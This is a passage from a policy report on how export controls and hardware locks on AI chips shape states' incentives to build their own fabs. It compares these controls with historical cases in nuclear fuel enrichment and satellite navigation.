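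Importers and producers would differ most in what they lose if caught cheating. Gan gives a state caught cheating the same payoff as in an open race, 1.0. An importer would also lose its licences and new chips. If that cut its payoff to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the critical window would shrink to 5.4 months, and cooperation would last until about month 25, using Gan's catch-up times. At a payoff of zero, it would last until about month 30. A producer would lose less, so the end of cooperation would stay closer to month 18.9. These payoffs are illustrative, as are Gan's.

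Importers and producers would also differ in how their chip stocks could be frozen during the pause. The follower's window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If neither side added chips, the window would stay at 12 months or more and, on Gan's other assumptions, the agreement could last for the whole pause. Suppliers could freeze an importer's stock by ending chip sales to it. Freezing a producer's stock would require the agreement to stop its fabs from making AI chips, and inspectors would have to confirm that they had stopped.

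## Have chip controls pushed states to build their own fabs?

American chip controls have given China stronger reasons to build its own chip industry and made Chinese companies more willing to buy from it. But China had wanted such an industry for more than a decade before the controls began, and the controls also slowed the industry's growth by cutting off foreign machines and expertise. Governments elsewhere have subsidised fabs mainly because they feared shortages. No AI agreement is in force, so no state has built a fab to escape one. The evidence on how states would react to hardware locks therefore comes from export controls and one dispute over a suspected off-switch.

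### Why a dependent state might pay for self-sufficiency

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a state has power over a trading partner if it can stop trade the partner needs, because it can then demand something for continuing it. This power grows with the partner's gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be to replace them. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought a large share of the exports of small states in south-eastern Europe. The trade was vital to them but minor for Germany, so only Germany could credibly threaten to end it. By this reasoning, a dependent state should spread its trade over several partners or, if it can afford to, make the goods itself.

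In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that some networks, such as international payments, run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Control of a hub matters more than the volume of trade. Lithography machines, for example, are a tiny part of world trade, but a fab cannot make advanced chips without them. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear being shut out to look for ways around the hub. A chip that reports its location would let a supplier watch the chip's owner, and a chip that needs an operating licence would let the issuer shut the owner out.

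Both theories imply that a state should pay for its own supply when

p × L > K

- p is the chance that the supplier cuts it off.
- L is the loss that home production would prevent.
- K is the extra cost of producing at home instead of importing.

A supplier can therefore push a customer toward self-sufficiency without cutting anyone off, if the customer comes to think a cut-off is more likely. But K is far larger for a state with no fabs, which would have to build almost everything from scratch, than for one that already makes chips. Controls and locks should therefore encourage new production mostly in states that are already close to it.

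### How China responded to American controls

In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. ZTE suspended its main operations within weeks and resumed them only after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its management. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the episode as a turning point for China's leaders, who used it to justify an aggressive pursuit of self-reliance.

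| Year | Controls | Response in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ban on supplying ZTE | Beijing tells local governments to do everything they can for the chip industry |
| 2019 | Restrictions on Huawei; the Dutch government stops an EUV sale to SMIC at American urging | YMTC begins replacing its American suppliers |
| 2020 | Restrictions on selling SMIC machines for advanced chips | Huawei stockpiles American chips |
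| 2022–2023 | Country-wide limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines; Japan and the Netherlands add their own | Chipmakers stockpile foreign machines |
| 2024–2025 | Further limits on machines, memory and companies | The industry ministry tells telecom operators to remove foreign chips by 2027 |

YMTC is the clearest case of a company reacting to the threat of American controls. In 2019, no significant control yet applied to the memory maker, but it feared future ones, so it and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on replacing American equipment. It had been preparing for three years when American engineers left its fab in 2022.

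China also spent more on chips. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The Chinese economy doubled in size over the same decade, so as a share of national output the 2024 round was only about a fifth larger than the first, which came four years before the ZTE ban. The fund is only part of China's public spending on chips, which CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates at $150 billion since 2014.

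Chinese companies' purchasing changed more. The government had pressed them for decades to buy domestic chips and machines, but they had mostly resisted because foreign ones were better. Once they feared losing access to foreign products, their interests matched the government's. Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15 per cent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, when the official target was 30 per cent.

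Some of that jump may come from stockpiling. Chinese fabs bought foreign machines early, ahead of expected controls, and in 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker said these customers were still struggling to absorb their purchases. Stockpiling would have held down the domestic share while the buying lasted and raised it afterwards. Also, most of the domestic machines go to production lines for older chips, which are of little use for AI.

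The output figures are less useful as evidence. Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, but weak demand for phones and computers explains the fall better than the controls do. CSIS's localisation paper links the fall to the controls, but the main ones came in October, so they could have affected only the last three months of the year.

### What China would have done anyway

China's government called for self-sufficiency in chips in a 2006 science plan. Its Made in China 2025 programme followed in 2015, with a technical road map that set targets of domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. Both plans preceded the ZTE ban, and the EUV target was more ambitious than anything China has achieved since, so the controls probably did not give Beijing the idea of self-sufficiency.

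CSIS's study of the toolmakers compares chips with solar cells and electric cars. The United States did not restrict exports for either of those industries, and China came to dominate solar manufacturing, including the machines that make the cells. Tesla helped build China's electric-car supply chain by training local suppliers, who now also serve its competitors. Chinese companies can evidently become independent of foreign suppliers with foreign help, and they have done so faster in these two industries than in chips. But chipmaking technology is much harder, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without controls.

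Foreign toolmakers gave Chinese fabs similar help until October 2022. Their engineers planned production lines and fixed faults, and industry sources told CSIS that some did contract research on advanced processes. The controls ended that help for advanced chips. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they were also meant to keep China from developing its own advanced chipmaking machines, by withholding Western components.

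So the controls made China want independence more, but also made it harder to achieve. Research spending by China's listed toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, and somewhat more slowly in the last two years of CSIS's data, which suggests that the controls didn't start a boom. However, domestic equipment sales jumped later, and CSIS's paper on localisation concludes from this that the controls clearly sped up the process. Most plausibly, they sped up the adoption of machines China could already make. It is still unknown whether they have brought a domestic EUV machine any closer.

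### Studies that try to isolate the effect

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an older US rule that allows an unusually good comparison. In 2006 the US government drafted export controls on 77 categories of goods with military uses that were sold to China. It dropped 18 of them after public comments, and the rule took effect for the other 59 in 2007. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

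The affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the shortfall. The firms' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled, which was a narrower but much larger effect.

This is the best evidence that controls cause innovation, but some of the extra patents may have come from Chinese state programmes instead. Officials kept goods on the list partly because of their military value, and China's 2006 science plan had just started large state programmes in strategic technologies. Patents also don't show that firms can build working machines. Seventeen years after the rule, Chinese toolmakers still sold mostly equipment for older chips.

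The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared about 150 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not on it. Being put on the list cut revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. It had no clear effect on solvency, but the sample leaves out firms that failed quickly, because it includes only those that kept reporting for at least three years. The real losses could also be smaller, since the data would miss any business that a firm on the list moved to a new company.

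Studies have reached conflicting results on how listing affects firms' research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised firms' research intensity by 16.6 per cent in the following year, partly through government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity. Intensity can be misleading here because it usually means spending as a share of revenue. If a firm's revenue fell by 14 per cent and its research budget stayed the same, its intensity would rise by about 16 per cent.

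The controls may also have reduced the flow of knowledge into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the restricted fields, compared with other fields. Companies file patents where they expect to sell, though, so the fall may partly reflect lost sales.

These findings are consistent if controls hurt the firms that use foreign technology and help the Chinese firms that can replace it. A listed chipmaker can then shrink while a domestic toolmaker gains customers it could not win before. The toolmakers matter more for independent production. None of these studies measures whether a government built a fab it would not otherwise have built, and it is hard to see how one could, because we cannot observe China without the controls.

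### The suspected off-switch in Nvidia's chips

The closest thing to a test of hardware locks is China's response to a suspected lock in Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of checking their location. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the controls. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and no public evidence has contradicted it.

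Chinese officials then reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. Nvidia appears to have lost these sales merely because a tracking law might be passed.

Beijing also had other reasons to act. It wanted orders for Huawei and its domestic rivals, and it was in the middle of trade talks with Washington. Two weeks before the summons, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said the aim of selling such chips was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That remark gave Beijing reason to worry about dependence even if the chips had no hidden off-switch. The security complaint may have been sincere, a bargaining move or both. It still shows that Beijing treats remote control of its chips as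 an unacceptable risk, at least when Washington might have that control.

Washington then offered a better chip, Nvidia's H200. On 15 January 2026 it began to consider export licences for the chip case by case, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Buyers had to accept third-party testing, a cap on volume and limits on military use. Chatham House notes that Washington also imposed a 25 per cent tariff. Beijing discouraged purchases "unless absolutely necessary" and, according to CSIS's localisation paper, planned to limit how many advanced chips companies could import.

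By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in its latest quarter (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that month that smugglers were bringing computers containing them into China. The Chinese government is refusing to depend on Nvidia, although the country's companies would probably accept that dependence.

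### What the Chip Security Act would require

As of 5 December 2026, the act was close to becoming law but had not passed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that the sponsors then needed no other approval to attach it.

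The Chip Security Act's requirements are mild compared with an operating licence. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to make exporters secure their chips with a way to detect illegal diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version lets the department choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic visits to data centres. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit, and argues for short-notice inspections like those at nuclear sites. None of these methods would stop a chip from working, so the act would not cause a state that left an AI agreement to lose the use of its chips, although a supplier could later use the location signals to identify which chips to stop supporting.

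The industry has publicly disagreed about whether chip-tracking mechanisms are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. Importers may therefore get location reporting from their supplier before any law or treaty requires it.

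The July 2025 draft of the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025) states that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI. Tracking chips is in tension with that goal, because the more a country builds on American chips, the more it has to lose if the US government later asks for a stronger mechanism.

The same package includes two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's servicing ban, so toolmakers such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

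### Would more sales keep China dependent?

Lutnick's argument has serious defenders. If Chinese companies can buy good foreign chips, they order fewer from Huawei, and their programmers keep writing for Nvidia's software. The Fudan analysis also argues, from China's perspective, that a complete cut-off could speed up the switch to Chinese chips, while limited sales of weaker chips could keep China a follower for a long time.

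Supporters of sales add that controls damage the supplier. *Securing Technological Leadership*, by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, finds that American companies hit by the controls struggled to find new customers and lost $130 billion in market value. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would reduce American chip companies' sales by about $77 billion in the first year, leaving them less to spend on research. In that model, however, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain $62 billion between them. This weakens the claim that American restraint mainly helps Chinese rivals, at least at first, and shows that much depends on whether American allies follow the same rules. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* defends controls on related grounds, arguing that the greater danger is foreign competitors undercutting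 the controls.

Selling chips to China would probably do little at present to slow its own chip production. Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of memory rather than by demand, so competition from Nvidia might lower its prices but would not reduce its output. Sales would also add to the stock of chips that China could use after leaving an agreement. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so a million H200s would match the upper estimate of what China could make alone in the first year after a cut-off. Unless those chips carried locks, they would make leaving easier for China for years after the sale.

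The case for sales is stronger for chipmaking machines, because selling ASML's machines to China deprives ASML's Chinese rivals of practice in working fabs. But each machine also increases the number of chips China can make, so a supplier can't keep China dependent on its machines without adding to China's chipmaking capacity.

All of these strategies assume that the buyer will accept dependence. The H200 episode suggests that Beijing will forgo useful chips to avoid it. Liu and colleagues describe how this can become a cycle in which the target learns to do without the supplier, the supplier loses leverage, and both sides have more reason to separate further. This can also happen when China is the supplier. They cite research showing that when China cut rare-earth exports in 2010, industries elsewhere that relied on those metals innovated more.

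### Why other governments subsidise fabs

The United States passed its CHIPS Act in 2022, with about $53 billion for manufacturing, research and training. Shortages during the pandemic had stopped production at car plants, and officials worried that a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of advanced chips. The law also reflects rivalry with China, since it bars companies that take the money from expanding advanced production there for ten years. A treaty that put foreign locks on American chips was not a realistic prospect in 2022, so it cannot explain the law.

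Europe followed with its own Chips Act in 2023. It aimed to mobilise €43 billion and double Europe's share of world production to 20 per cent by 2030, though EU auditors expect it to fall well short. TSMC's fab in Dresden, the best-known project, will make chips for cars and industry. European governments worry about relying on American AI, and Chatham House attributes part of the interest in "sovereign AI" to Washington's unpredictability. So far they have responded mostly with data centres and models, which still run on imported chips.

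The Gulf states have responded to controls by bargaining for better access to chips, which costs a rich state with no chip industry far less than becoming independent. The United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over ten years. According to Fudan, the United States authorised sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Abu Dhabi has owned most of GlobalFoundries, a large chipmaker, for over a decade but has not built a fab at home.

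India's $10 billion programme began in December 2021, before the main AI chip controls. The government wanted manufacturing jobs, fewer electronics imports and protection from shortages. Its first large fab will make 28-nanometre and older chips, which are used in cars and appliances but are of little use for AI.

A government's choice of inputs for its fabs is better evidence of its motive than its speeches. A fab meant to protect supply can rely on allied machines, chemicals and engineers, because its purpose is to keep chips available during an earthquake, a war or a shortage somewhere else. A fab meant to withstand a cut-off has to replace reliable foreign inputs with worse domestic ones, as YMTC did. By this test, the American, European and Indian programmes aim for supply security, and only China is spending heavily to escape other states' control. But a fab can later be used for something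 other than its original purpose. If the United States left an agreement and its allies supported the decision, fabs built for supply security would replace its locked chips just as well as fabs built to withstand a cut-off.

### Would a treaty lock provoke the same reaction?

A rival imposes export controls on its own terms, usually to keep the target behind, and can change them at short notice. A state would accept a treaty lock, by contrast, in return for limits on its rivals. The same mechanism would be in everyone's chips, and members could inspect the design, which should at least settle arguments about hidden functions. If several states had to agree before anyone lost a licence, a quarrel with one of them would matter less.

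The lock would also make a cut-off much worse, because it would reach the chips already installed. Suppose losing new supplies would do a state 100 units of harm, and the state sees a 30 per cent chance of that under export controls. Home production that prevented the loss would be worth up to 30. If losing the installed chips as well raised the harm to 250, home production of unlocked chips would be worth less than before only if the treaty cut the chance of a lockout below 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, and home production could not replace all the locked chips at once. But a treaty would have to make a cut-off much less likely than it is under the export controls it replaces before it weakened the motive to build.

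Members partly control their risk of losing their licences, since a state that follows the rules and never wants to leave should keep them. It might still fear a false accusation, or a future government that wants to withdraw. YMTC began to hedge when it faced no significant controls, so a state that had signed a treaty under which it could lose its licences would probably hedge too.

Negotiators could ease China's fear by giving it a share of the signing keys or a veto over shutdowns, but China would then lose less by leaving the agreement.

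## What did supplier leverage lead to in nuclear fuel and satellite navigation?

In both cases, a few rich or technically strong states built their own supply, usually over five to twenty years, while most states kept using the dominant supplier. Most of the states that built their own supply stayed in the agreements they had joined and could more easily ignore the supplier's wishes. Nuclear fuel is the closer parallel to an operating licence, because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two and the supplier can attach conditions to each delivery.

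### Dependence on American enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to the few per cent that most power reactors need, and can also raise it above 90 per cent for nuclear weapons.

The United States built three enrichment plants for its weapons programme and later sold their spare capacity to reactor owners at home and abroad. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes how Washington shared reactors but kept enrichment technology secret, expecting countries that needed fuel to accept American controls. An American offer of cheap and plentiful fuel also discouraged six West European states that were considering a joint enrichment plant in the 1950s.

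By 1974 demand exceeded what the plants could supply. GAO, the American government's audit office, reported in early 1975 that the plants could fuel at most about 320,000 megawatts of reactor capacity. Signed contracts already covered 273,000 megawatts, and customers had asked for another 91,000. In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled the plants, stopped signing long-term contracts.

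The commission resumed contracting in August, but only to deal with the pending requests. All 15 American requests and 33 foreign ones got firm contracts. The other 45 foreign requests got contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Three days before he left office, President Nixon promised to supply these customers even without that approval. The commission then closed its order book and left the next plants to private companies, none of which had committed to building one. According to a late-1970s memo at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the order book had stayed closed for five years, and the United States was still losing foreign customers after reopening it.

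A shortage caused the suspension, but customers could see that politics affected who got fuel. During the suspension, the commission signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them. It also took six firm contracts from Japan's allocation and gave five of them to West European customers, most of whom had applied later. GAO warned that doubts about American supply would encourage competitors and could make Washington lose its influence over other countries' nuclear policies.

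### The 1978 Act and the Tarapur dispute

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A state without recognised nuclear weapons could now buy American fuel only if it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear facilities, including any it had built itself. It also needed American consent to reprocess the spent fuel, which yields plutonium. After two years, the Act applied these terms to existing customers as well, though they had already built their reactors.

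India refused to accept them. Its two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, used enriched uranium. Under the 1963 fuel agreement, as the foreign minister explained to the Parliament of India (1981), the United States would supply the fuel, and India would use no other enriched uranium there until 1993, so India could not arrange a second supplier. An earlier statement to the Parliament of India (1978) blamed a late shipment on the bill, which Congress was still debating. In 1980 President Carter approved two more shipments against the regulator's advice, and the Senate let them go ahead by two votes.

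In July 1982, the United States proposed that France take over supplying fuel for Tarapur, according to the foreign minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (1982), India's upper house. France supplied the fuel until its arrangement ran out in 1993, when Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that it would stop. China and later Russia then sold India fuel for Tarapur. India had built most of its other reactors to run on natural uranium, so an embargo on enriched uranium could not stop them, although a shortage of domestic uranium later reduced their output.

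Cutting off supply can also weaken the conditions attached to it. India claimed that once the fuel agreement ended in 1993, it could use the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel for any purpose, including weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, which argues the American side, rejects that claim. A state that had lost its chip licences could similarly argue that it no longer had to admit inspectors.

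India outlasted the restrictions. It had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and tested weapons again in 1998, but in 2005 President George W. Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, 2011).

### What the dependent states did

Europe's projects began before the 1974 halt, so the halt cannot have caused them. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands announced in late 1968 that they would jointly develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. They formed a company, Urenco, within three years. France led a rival group, Eurodif, which decided in 1974 to build a large plant using the older diffusion process. SIPRI attributes the European efforts to a desire for profit and an independent supply.

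European utilities still sought American contracts as a hedge. In March 1974 they had shown little interest, partly because they expected to buy from Urenco and Eurodif, but by the end of June they had filed 33 requests. GAO suggests that one reason was doubt that the European plants would be ready on time.

Urenco became a large supplier of enriched uranium. Its capacity reached 16.9 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, by the end of 2012, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). That was more than a quarter of the world total of about 58 million given in a market presentation by Harding. Urenco has also run a plant in New Mexico since 2010. Iran had less success as a minority shareholder in Eurodif, a foreign enrichment company. It acquired a tenth of the company in 1975 but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution, so its stake did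 not protect its supply when relations broke down.

Brazil took longer and ended up with much less. It had wanted its own fuel cycle since the late 1940s. In 1954 the United States blocked its purchase of German centrifuges, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015). Patti, in *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)*, finds that the oil crisis and the American contract changes of July 1974 sped up Brazil's plans. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply at least eight reactors and the full fuel cycle, including enrichment.

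The German deal disappointed Brazil. West Germany refused to transfer the centrifuge, saying it belonged to Urenco, and offered an unproven method instead. After 15 years, the deal had produced little for the civilian programme except an unfinished reactor and a failed enrichment project (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). In 1978, Brazil had also started a secret programme without a foreign partner. Its navy developed a working centrifuge in the early 1980s, which the government announced in 1987.

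Building a centrifuge was much easier than replacing imports. Brazil began an industrial enrichment plant only in 2004. In 2012, 34 years after Brazil started work on enrichment, its capacity was less than 100,000 units a year, according to Harding's figures. GAO estimates that one large reactor needs about that much, so Brazil could not fully supply even one.

Most states with reactors kept buying fuel. About 30 countries had nuclear power plants in 2012, but Harding lists only seven commercial enrichers. Sweden left Eurodif in 1974, probably because its nuclear plans were uncertain and it already had contracts with both the United States and the Soviet Union. A choice of suppliers gave Sweden some of the security of a domestic plant at far lower cost.

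### Did restrictions slow domestic programmes or encourage them?

Restrictions seem to have delayed the spread of enrichment without stopping it. SIPRI reached the same conclusion about American secrecy. Scholars disagree about how much that delay is worth today.

The best-known sceptic is Kemp, who studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Of the twenty, 13 had already done so according to Jenkins, or 14 according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Nextgov quotes Kemp's explanation that the technology for making nuclear weapons has stood still for half a century while states' own abilities have grown. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

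American officials had some warning of this. Burr describes a 1960 study by Union Carbide, a government contractor, which estimated how long countries would need to produce weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges. An industrial country such as Sweden would need about 5 years, Brazil or Israel about 6.5, and a country with little industry but with outside help about 8. Washington still persuaded its allies to keep centrifuge research secret. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission doubted that secrecy would work but thought it "worth trying".

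The secrecy lasted about 15 years. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) recounts how the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan then stole centrifuge technology from the Netherlands, and how it later reached Libya, Iran and North Korea. An alternative supplier can therefore weaken controls well beyond its own members, even if it follows the rules itself.

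There is also evidence that controls worked. Jenkins notes that they slow centrifuge programs and limit how well the machines perform. Kemp acknowledges that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they could not manage the research, and that technical barriers made such weaknesses worse. Most countries that learned to make centrifuges did not go on to make weapons, which Kemp attributes largely to their economic and security ties.

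*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014), analyses countries from 1950 to 2000. It finds that American sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred dependent states from starting weapons programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. Miller argues that deterrence is the main effect and is easy to miss, because only states with few ties to the United States still started programmes, so Washington mostly imposed sanctions on the hardest targets. SIPRI gives an example of the same pattern from the mid-1970s, when Washington pressed four countries to give up plants for enrichment or reprocessing. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, cancelled theirs, while Pakistan and Brazil resisted.

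*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) adds that civil nuclear programmes give a state more technical ability but also make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. If the same holds for AI, a state that imports many chips might be less likely to leave an agreement than one that has few. But the nuclear sanctions threatened a state's wider economy and security, and locking its chips alone would threaten much less.

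Leverage also depends on whether suppliers cooperate. Gheorghe argues that buyers get sensitive technology when sellers compete for their business, and that great powers can prevent this unless they are too hostile to work together. By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and only three did in the following four decades. American and Soviet cooperation on exports plausibly explains part of this slowdown, though other things changed too. An agreement on AI chips would probably need similar cooperation between the United States and China once China had enough chips to export.

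### Galileo and BeiDou

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is free to anyone with a receiver. The American military operates it, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and can still deny that signal in a particular area. European leaders wanted a system under civilian control and a share of the satellite navigation industry. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, despite American objections, and began offering services in December 2016. Galileo lost several years when a plan for private companies to pay for much of it collapsed in 2007.

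Europe kept cooperating with the United States on satellite navigation. In 2004 the two sides agreed on signals that would work together and would let the American military jam Galileo locally without disrupting its own GPS signal. Most new phones now use both systems. Galileo thus gave Europe a second supply while it kept access to GPS, which Galileo's users could fall back on when the system failed for about a week in July 2019.

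China had a clear military reason to build its own satellite navigation system, since its forces could not rely on an American signal in a war with the United States. It approved the system, BeiDou, in 1994 and launched the first satellites in 2000. BeiDou offered regional service from 2012 and completed global coverage in 2020. China also joined Galileo, the European system, as a partner in 2003, but grew frustrated when the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive parts.

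Two popular stories about BeiDou's origins rest on weak evidence. In one, the United States switched off GPS in 1993 for the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship it wrongly suspected of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The confrontation and the fruitless search are well documented, but the claim that the ship lost GPS comes mainly from later Chinese accounts. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, so to cut off one ship the United States would have had to jam the signal nearby or degrade it over a much wider area.

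In the other story, China lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 because the United States had interfered with GPS. A retired Chinese colonel told this story to a Hong Kong newspaper in 2009, and no public record confirms it. Even if true, the story cannot explain why China decided to build BeiDou, because China had approved the system in 1994. The stories may still matter politically, because even a false belief in a past cut-off can make a government fear another.

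### Who built, and who left

| Alternative | Start | First usable supply | What the builders did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | 1968 | Early 1970s | Kept their plants under inspection and competed with American suppliers |
| Eurodif | 1974 | 1979 | France sold fuel abroad and joined the NPT in 1992 |
| Brazil's centrifuges | 1978 | 1980s, in tiny amounts | Accepted full inspections and later joined the NPT |
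| BeiDou | 1994 | 2012 regionally, 2020 globally | China kept access to GPS |
| Galileo | 2002 | 2016 | The EU coordinated its signals with the United States |

Those who built alternatives already had strong engineering and either a large market or a government willing to pay for years without a return. They mostly used the alternatives to bargain. For example, West Germany went ahead with its nuclear deal with Brazil despite American pressure, but still joined the NPT that same year.

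North Korea is the main exception. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and made plutonium in a reactor it had built itself and fuelled with its own natural uranium. Independent supply made leaving possible, but North Korea was also poor and isolated, with little trade to lose. A state that produces its own supply but has large foreign markets would have more reason to stay.

### Where chips differ

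Making enough enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units by the usual estimate, and that amount has barely changed. The enrichment capacity that supplies one large reactor for a year could instead make material for about 20 bombs, so a plant far too small to end a country's dependence on imported fuel could still give it a weapon. A frontier AI developer's need for chips, by contrast, grows every year, so a small fab that was sufficient when a state left an agreement might soon be far too small for a race.

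Enriched uranium can be stored for decades, and a reactor built in the 1970s runs on much the same fuel today. An alternative supplier of fuel is therefore still useful if it arrives late. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, was also still useful when it arrived 14 years after its approval. But if AI chips kept improving at their recent pace of about 50 per cent a year, a producer that took 14 years to match today's best chip would then be almost 300 times behind the best chip available.

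The supply chain for chips is also much longer than the one for centrifuges. A basic centrifuge needs no part that only one company can make. A state that builds fabs may therefore remain exposed to its suppliers for longer than Brazil's navy did, even if it spends far more.

These differences should make leverage over chips last longer than leverage over enrichment, at least while states are racing to build the best models. The nuclear pattern could return if an agreement is meant to keep states from developing one particular capability, because better algorithms could let a state develop it with domestic chips.

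## Would an independent fab escape the agreement's mechanisms?

If a state's own fab makes compliant chips under inspection, the agreement's locks stay in place, although other members can no longer threaten to cut off the state's supply of finished chips. If the state withdraws, the fab could switch to making unlocked chips within a year. A hidden fab would escape almost all of the agreement's mechanisms, but probably no state today could build one for frontier AI chips.

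| Kind of fab | What stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agreement, making compliant chips | The threat to stop selling the state finished chips | Locks, licences and inspections |
| Declared, but switching to unlocked chips after withdrawal | Locks on new chips and inspections of the fab | Expiring licences on installed chips; cut-offs of machines, parts and materials |
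| Hidden | Locks on its chips, and inspections and sampling at fabs | Tracking of machines and memory, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |

### A domestic fab inside the agreement

If other members sign the licences, a state's home-made chips would stop working after it left, just as imported ones would. But the state would be manufacturing both the chips and the mechanism meant to disable them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into chips. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted.

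Aarne and Petrie suggest two ways around this. All data could pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Or each bloc could build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie oppose letting one bloc alone supply the guarantee processor, because that bloc could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

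A state that relied on rival-made enclosures would need foreign parts to make compliant chips but not to make unlocked ones. If the rival stopped supplying enclosures, this would disrupt only the production of compliant chips.

### How inspectors would monitor production

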